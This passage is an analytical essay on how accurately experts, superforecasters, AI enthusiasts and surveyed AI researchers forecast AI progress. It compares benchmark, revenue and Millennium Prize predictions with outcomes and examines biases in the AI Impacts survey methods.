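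Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. Without an option for stagnation, respondents might treat this as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP co-author, replied that the panellists could understand "best matching" and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy also said that asking about the panel's future opinion let the institute reward accurate answers.

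By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The criticism doesn't affect the benchmark questions, which have public results. The scenario question may also have measured something different from the other questions. The public gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts did, although they expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts the institute compared.

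### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Several LEAP forecasts for later years have already proved too low:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
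| Longest software tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time | By the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3.0 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath error was the largest. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score more than four years before then. Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026, so his forecast may have been for 2025, when the score was about 40%. That would reduce his error from more than 60 percentage points to about eight.

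The programming result is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, matching the experts' median forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. Because the question uses the highest score by any model, one lucky run can determine the result. However, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight of the 15 problems, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

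The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can do by how long they take human experts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast this measure for the end of the year. When the survey began, the longest tasks on which AI succeeded 80% of the time took about 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters, which were six minutes apart.

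Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a higher forecast. In summer 2025, one LEAP panellist had estimated that this measure was growing four- to tenfold a year. Even at fourfold growth, task length would have risen from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.9 hours by the end of December. At the same rate, it would rise from 3.1 hours in May to eight hours in early 2027, before either group's median date.

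Todd also lists AI use at work as an underestimate, since most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of US work hours by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP's survey gave panellists a figure of 2% for late 2024, so those who answered 4% expected use to double. A later version of the research behind the 2% estimate raised it to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, and these panellists overestimated how quickly people would adopt AI.

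These early results favour people who expect fast progress, because events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low but usually can't show that it was too high. If driverless cars provide only 5% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, superforecasters will have been closer than experts, but those forecasts can't be scored yet. The early failures are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about which group will have the best record over the whole panel.

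### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). All categories of expert, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

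AI systems made two such breakthroughs within 15 months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

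Hardly any group of forecasters had expected this so soon. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027, and the median date among AI researchers in a December 2024 survey was about 2054. On Metaculus, 230 people gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Only 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), which also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2035.

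The official LEAP scores may look very different, because the panel's question depends on the Clay institute's rules. A solution counts only if a suitable journal has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Neither result can meet those conditions by the end of 2027, so the first part of the question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The median expert's forecast of 10% will then have a squared error of only 0.01. If the question had been only whether AI would find a proof by then, the squared error would have been 0.81.

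Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Good forecasters often gain tournament points by noticing such details, but someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do needs a forecast of when it will do the mathematics, without the delay for publication. The 2030 question should be more informative. If either result qualifies by then, the squared error will be about 0.64 for the median expert and 0.36 for Mayland.

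Resolving the question might still take some judgement. If AI only helped, five specialist mathematicians must agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible otherwise. Alpöge guided the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier-Stokes announcement led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's models had used the work of two mathematicians who were close to a similar breakthrough.

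The panellists' explanations show how knowledge of a component could mislead. Several argued that current language models couldn't produce the new concepts required, and that progress would need an entirely different architecture. One made the more technical argument that reinforcement learning needs problems with rewards, and nobody had yet worked out how to construct these for mathematics beyond the level of human experts. The difficulty was real, but AI still solved such problems a year later. People who expected faster progress argued in less detail that computers can check mathematics and that AI's scores had been rising quickly.

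### Ranking the groups

In the comparison described earlier, Todd ranked experts ahead of superforecasters and the public, and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

LEAP's data support the first part of this ranking for forecasts from 2025. Where the two groups clearly disagreed, superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts. But the gap was often tiny compared with the error they shared. On the Millennium Prize question the medians were almost identical, and on LiveCodeBench Pro a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Knowing which of two random panellists was a superforecaster would have helped little in choosing between them.

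The evidence about company leaders is weaker, because LEAP didn't collect their forecasts on the same questions. They chose what to predict in public, and observers choose which predictions to remember. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one accurate prediction. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within 18 months, and later press reports identified it as Navier-Stokes. OpenAI announced a solution to that problem about 20 months after he spoke. Elon Musk was much less accurate. In December 2024 he considered it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

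Leaders also see unreleased models and have a commercial interest in confident predictions. If inside information explains their accuracy, other staff at leading laboratories should have an advantage too. LEAP found no consistent difference between industry experts and others, but it had few members from those laboratories, so it can't rule out such an advantage.

Todd's ranking also mostly concerns capabilities and revenue. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right. Amodei's period hasn't ended, but the group that is most accurate on benchmarks may not be the most accurate on AI's effects.

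### Superforecasters change their minds

As late as December 2025, experts tended to expect faster progress than superforecasters where the two disagreed. This began to change on some questions in the next wave. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters gave the earliest median date for AI to beat a record that superforecasters had set on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a later wave, superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050.

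| Wave | Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| Late 2025 | Year by which three companies with at most five staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 |
| Published February 2026 | AI beats the superforecasters' ForecastBench record | 2030 | 2028 |
| April–May 2026 | AI succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
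| April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | 2047 |
| May–June 2026 | Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The questions differ from one wave to the next, which weakens this comparison. Superforecasters may always have expected rapid progress on software tasks and slow progress with cars. But the institute repeated one question in the spring 2026 wave, asking how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters revised about twice as much as experts, closing about half the gap.

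The dates by which each group gives AGI an even chance are also later than those in the table, which assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panellists gave that a median chance of 80%. Combining the medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for experts and by 2047 for superforecasters. The three-year gap between the groups is also small compared with the experts' typical range, in which the middle half of the probability fell between 2039 and 2065.

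ForecastBench is the best early sign that the superforecasters' revisions improved their accuracy. By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The results were more consistent with a tie than with an AI win, but even a tie in 2026 makes 2028 look more plausible than 2030.

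This was also the only question on which superforecasters were the specialists, because they knew how forecasting tournaments work. Many used that knowledge to explain why AI would beat the human record early. Humans had set the record once, in 2024, while companies could enter new AI systems every two weeks until one succeeded by luck. Many of the tournament questions were also about weather, sport and financial data, where computers have an advantage. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, therefore objects to calling the group "bullish" about AI. But the superforecasters' knowledge of the test seems to have helped them forecast when AI would beat it.

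### Learning or imitation?

Superforecasters may have revised more because they responded better to evidence, or because they noticed that better-informed people expected faster progress. The institute publishes the results of its waves, so panellists can easily see what others think. Copying the experts would explain why the gap narrowed, but not why superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts did. They might instead have copied company leaders, who expected faster progress than either group.

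Someone can be skilled at choosing which specialist to believe without being a specialist. Mayland didn't know how to solve the Navier-Stokes problem or train a model to do so, and as he put it, "nobody's going to know everything about everything". Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his Millennium Prize forecast, and he spent much of his effort deciding how seriously to take it. He gave this informed person's claim more weight than most of the panel seem to have done, and his 40% for 2030 was about twice the median of either group.

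As Sarma and colleagues suggest, repeating a question can help separate real learning from noise. When asked again about AI's importance, about three-quarters of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. These large changes nearly cancelled out, so some were probably noise or second thoughts about what the levels meant. The average rise is more informative than any one person's revision.

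A better test would randomly show some superforecasters the experts' latest median forecasts before they make their own, and show others only the latest benchmark results. If both groups revised their forecasts equally, they would be learning from events, but if only the group shown the medians revised, it would be relying on the experts. Its forecasts might still be accurate, but generalists would then be doing well on AI partly because specialists publish what they know, and they could do much worse without specialists to read.

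### Junior AI enthusiasts and their forecasts for 2025

Another survey tested people who follow AI closely but are mostly neither prominent experts nor superforecasters. The AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

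Their median forecasts were fairly accurate on benchmarks:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
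| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On FrontierMath, most LEAP panellists seem to have expected less than Todd's 32%, even though they answered later in the same year. A large group of enthusiasts therefore came closer than many highly cited experts. Following new AI models every week may have been better preparation than a long research career, but the enthusiasts had also chosen to join a survey about fast AI progress, so they were likely to do well in a year when progress was fast.

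The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck, because it pooled forecasts with opposite errors. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

The analyst, who works at Epoch AI, had made a more detailed forecast and done worse. He knew that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and the rest at research level. Since models seemed likely to solve most of the graduate-level problems, he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025. But difficulty for humans was a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. Epoch AI created the benchmark, so this is a small example of inside knowledge leading to a worse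 forecast than the crowd's.

Revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still well short of the result. Respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the true value only 58% of the time, compared with 70–87% on the benchmarks. Knowing a lot about AI models didn't prepare them to forecast sales, which depend on customers as well as on what the models can do.

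Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to each question. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

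People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Accuracy on next year's benchmarks therefore didn't show which group was right about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Forecasters also disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards such a system. This was part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and expected AGI to take several decades.

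### The *AI 2027* authors' own grades

The AI Futures Project's grade for its own scenario depended partly on how the individual predictions were combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached their first figure, 65% of the predicted pace, by averaging within categories such as benchmarks and revenue before combining the categories. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

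The grade for METR's task-length measure depends on what counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Outside graders might have chosen the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

The scenario was more accurate about some components than about the system that combines them. Computing power grew roughly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest single training run, which companies keep secret. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. A forecaster could have been right about chip supply and still wrong about how fast AI was speeding up its own development.

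*AI 2027* overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. For September 2026, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although it was too fast overall. The *AI 2027* team lengthened its timelines in response to slower progress, then shortened them again in November 2026, as did the forecasting group Sentinel.

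## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most people who publish AI research know one part of the subject well. A typical paper might describe a cheaper way to train image models or measure how well chatbots translate, and researchers can write it without forming a view on chip supply, investment or how quickly companies will adopt AI. Published researchers are therefore closer to component specialists in learning algorithms than to experts on AI as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, but only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans.

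Some researchers, such as those who train the largest models, see more of the system because they have to consider computing power, data and algorithms together. But surveys pool their forecasts with those of everyone else who publishes. The pooled forecasts for AI as a whole depend heavily on how the question is worded. On narrow tasks, the largest known errors are in forecasts about mathematics, a subject close to the researchers' own work.

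### Ninety-five early predictions

The first attempt to compare experts with non-experts used published predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which the Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI, had gathered from books, papers and websites. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

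Sarma and colleagues cite this analysis for its finding that experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, but that comparison rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a philosophical argument. They agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

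People still cite the original finding, sometimes in a stronger form. The website Breezy Scroll, reporting on the 2023 survey, cited 2012 research as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Similar predicted dates don't imply similar accuracy, and most of the 95 dates hadn't yet passed in 2012. The collection includes some confident predictions that failed, but it can't show whether experts forecast better than other people.

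### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

People who publish predictions may not be typical of their field. To avoid this problem, AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. It has run this Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with almost identical questions. The first three waves gave these dates for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL):

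| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A response rate of 15% could bias the results, but AI Impacts has done more than most survey organisers to limit this. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It paid respondents, typically $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also looked up details of non-respondents and found that women had responded at about 66% of the average rate and people with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities at 84%. The second group expected HLMI earlier than others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

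Half the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ("fixed-years" questions). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90% ("fixed-probabilities" questions). Each version gives three points on the same curve, so both should produce the same forecast. In 2023 the fixed-years group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

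Researchers' date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. For the 32 narrow tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI forecasts on detailed knowledge of what machines could nearly do, the two kinds of forecast should have moved together more closely. Many of them seem to have responded to the same public events as everyone else.

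Generalists at the time gave somewhat earlier dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists two median forecasts for general AI: 2039 from Metaculus in 2023 (which fell to 2031 by 2025) and 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. The definitions differ, and HLMI is a demanding standard, so researchers could have answered 2047 while agreeing with these forecasters in substance, but they could not have answered 2116.

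### One event, two dates

Occupations, which FAOL asks about, consist of tasks, which HLMI asks about. A machine that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a date 69 years earlier than the 774 who answered the FAOL question. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but the same chance of FAOL only by 2037.

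*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* considers several explanations and doesn't settle on one:

- **Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain most of the gap, researchers would have to consider such a disruption very likely.
- **Examples.** Before the FAOL question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Support theory predicts that listing obstacles in this way would make full automation seem further off.
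- **Physical work.** "Occupations" may bring to mind hands and tools, while "tasks" may bring to mind work on a computer.
- **Adoption.** People may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The last explanation has some indirect support, since even a careful reader can misread the question. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules out a deployment requirement. AI Impacts could easily test the explanation about examples by asking half of the FAOL group about full automation before mentioning any particular job.

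These explanations make the researchers look less confused, but they don't make the date more useful. A government that wants to know when machines could do all human work has two answers from the same profession in the same month, only one of them within most people's working lives. The difference comes from how the question was worded, and it is far larger than any disagreement between specialists and generalists on the same question.

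There are two reasonable replies. First, Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future of AI, and that rough guesses from many well-informed people are better than whatever assumption a policy would otherwise contain. Second, the surveys may be more reliable about changes in forecasts than about the forecast dates themselves, because biased wording should affect every wave similarly. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Both shifts were statistically significant among people who received the fixed-probabilities version. This is good evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show that their new dates were right.

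### From answers to a single date

AI Impacts calculated the dates 2047 and 2116 from individual respondents' answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the calculation first fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Both steps involve choices that affect the resulting dates.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, to each person's answers. Suppose someone gives FAOL a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 29% within 50. The fitted curve reaches 50% after about 100 years, although the person gave no estimate beyond 50 years. A different family of curves could fit the same three points and reach 50% much later, or never. The choice of curve matters most for FAOL, because its combined date in 2023 was 93 years away and the fixed-years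 questions usually stopped at 50.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and takes the year when the average reaches 50% as the group's date. An average of 50% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the group says 95% and the other half says 5%. Taking the median answer would give a different date. In the 2016 wave, the median answer for an even chance of FAOL was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while the averaged curve reached 50% at 120 years.

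Adamczewski rates how much each of these choices matters. He recommends showing the range of individual responses and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, because a headline that uses only HLMI hides the survey's largest source of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already described its own HLMI date as biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the FAOL group's chance by then was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Averaging the two groups equally gives a 30% to 50% chance by 2047 and puts the date for a 50% chance between 2047 and 2116. Averaging makes sense only if both questions are about the same event. If the FAOL group was forecasting adoption, including its answers would make a forecast of capability worse.

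### Forecasts for narrow tasks

The surveys also cover tasks such as folding laundry and writing songs, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could automate it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 about 250 people gave estimates for each task.

| Task | Wave | Even chance by | What happened |
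|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2016 | About 2022 | Too early; the 2023 wave still put it in the future |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website | 2023 | 2028 | Within reach of AI agents by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 at the latest |
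| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 at the latest |

The 2016 forecasts about language were fairly accurate. Researchers were too optimistic about laundry, which requires a robot to handle soft objects, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. As with LEAP, forecasts that were too late can be identified sooner than those that were too early, so an average error calculated from the table would be biased. For example, the 2023 group's forecast of 2040 for installing the wiring in a new house may still prove too early.

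Researchers also misjudged the order in which tasks would become possible. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. That gap was too long, because AI solved such a problem in about 2026 and could not have written the novel in about 2006.

The clearest failure is the fourth wave, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that its median date for a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. The 2023 wave's date was 2050, so the forecast had moved four years in the wrong direction, although the difference may come from sampling or from how each date was calculated. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in the same month the results were published. Under the survey's definition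 of "feasible", the task may have been feasible from late 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

The LEAP panellists' dates were also too late, but earlier than the researchers'. This may be because the panellists answered eight or nine months later and their question counted AI that only helped with a solution. Even so, training in machine learning gave the researchers no visible advantage on this question.

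Respondents in later waves gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts carried over from 2016. Some of this shift is reasonable, as the laundry forecast shows. But the 2022 respondents answered only a few months before ChatGPT's release, and their profession had become more cautious about narrow tasks during the six years when the methods behind ChatGPT were developing. Respondents also gave future dates for some tasks that machines could arguably do already. They may have applied strict standards. They may also not have known what colleagues in other subfields had achieved, which is a natural risk for component specialists.

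Forecasts about AI research are harder to score. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2035, and of being able to research and write one by 2042. In November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for each human workday. It concluded that these companies were close to handing the execution of research over to AI completely. Deciding what to investigate is a separate skill, so this doesn't prove that AI can produce a good paper unaided. But 2042 now looks late, even though the respondents were forecasting the automation of their own job.

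### Differences between groups of researchers

If some kinds of researcher forecast better than others, users could give their answers more weight. The surveys and one set of interviews have compared several groups:

| Characteristic | Difference in opinion |
|---|---|
| Region of undergraduate degree | In 2016 those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74; in 2023 those from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else |
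| Place of publication | Authors at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full 2023 sample |
| Seniority and citations | No clear relationship with HLMI dates in 2016; seniority had little effect on expectations of extremely bad outcomes in 2023 |
| Time spent thinking about AI risk | More thought went with higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes |
| Gender | Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
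| Employer | Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies |

The last row comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The two groups agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Inside information could explain the company researchers' view, but so could their choice to work for firms that expect rapid progress, and 25 people are too few to tell.

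None of these differences of opinion has been shown to correspond to a difference in accuracy. The region where someone earned their first degree is the strongest predictor of their forecast, but it is hard to see why it would give them better information about AI. If people educated in Asia turn out to have been more accurate, the reason could again be optimism in a period of fast progress.

The row on place of publication comes closest to comparing specialities. The two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, concentrate on machine learning, while two of the venues that AI Impacts added in 2023, AAAI and IJCAI, also cover older parts of AI such as planning and formal reasoning. Answers were similar across venues, which suggests that a researcher's approach to AI has little effect on their forecast, although many authors publish at several of these conferences. A direct comparison of subfields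 would be more useful, and other researchers may be able to make one, because the survey asks people which area of AI they have worked in longest and AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses.

When AI Impacts asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91. Natural and social science came second, with 77, and healthcare third. Respondents most often skipped the question about when machines could do an AI researcher's job, although 90% still answered it. This may be the inside view again, with researchers' own jobs seeming hard to automate because they know the difficulties.

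Researchers don't always exaggerate the importance of their own work. AI Impacts asked them how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress most. They gave the least importance to researchers' effort and progress in algorithms, which are their own contributions. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question. Still, the answers don't suggest that algorithm specialists think only algorithms matter.

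### Asking specialists only about their subfield

Robin Hanson, the economist who had called for a test of experts on less disputed questions, proposed a way to use specialists' knowledge without asking them for a forecast of AI as a whole. In 2012 he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability. He then extrapolated. The specialist describes something they have watched closely, and simple arithmetic supplies the forecast:

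years remaining = years observed × (1 − share covered) ÷ share covered

About a dozen experts typically answered 5–10%, and they had noticed no acceleration. At 10%, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 180 years, and at 5% it gives 380 years. Hanson concluded that a typical subfield would take two to four centuries to reach human level.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks a similar question, about the share of the distance covered since the respondent began working in the area. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that people gave when asked directly about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This offers some support for the HLMI date, since researchers reached a similar figure without imagining the whole system.

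The survey's results differ from Hanson's estimate of centuries partly because the two groups were describing different periods. Hanson's experts looked back over 20 years that included long stretches of slow progress. The survey's median respondent had been in their area for five years, all during the rapid growth of deep learning. Someone who thinks those five years covered 20% of the distance to human level would forecast another 20 years at the same pace. An estimate of 10% would give 45 years, and 30% would give about 12. Nobody can measure that distance precisely enough to choose between these percentages, so a small difference in impression can change the forecast by decades.

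The method also assumes a constant rate of progress. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, 19 years is too long. But HLMI requires machines to reach human level at everything, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest subfield will take. If half of the areas take longer than 19 years and each one is necessary, HLMI must take longer too.

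That objection is weaker if one general method can solve problems from many subfields. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions, which used to be separate research problems with their own techniques. A translation specialist in 2012 might have correctly judged how good translation techniques were and how fast they were improving, but still had no reason to forecast that a method from outside the subfield would replace them.

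Hanson's estimate has done badly so far. At 5–10% every 20 years, a typical subfield would have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level ability between 2012 and 2026. Instead, machines reached or passed most people's ability in translation and essay writing, and solved mathematical problems that had defeated human experts. Some physical skills have moved more slowly, so a few subfields may still fit his estimate. The specialists he asked may have described the past accurately, but progress sped up after the autumn of 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning began to spread to one subfield after another.

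The survey's projection is for 2042, so it can't be checked yet. Researchers could test the method more fairly by asking specialists in each area the same question every year and comparing their answers with measured progress on fixed tests. This would show whether specialists can at least judge how fast their own subfield is progressing, as the method assumes.

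## Forecasts built from hardware, neuroscience and algorithm estimates

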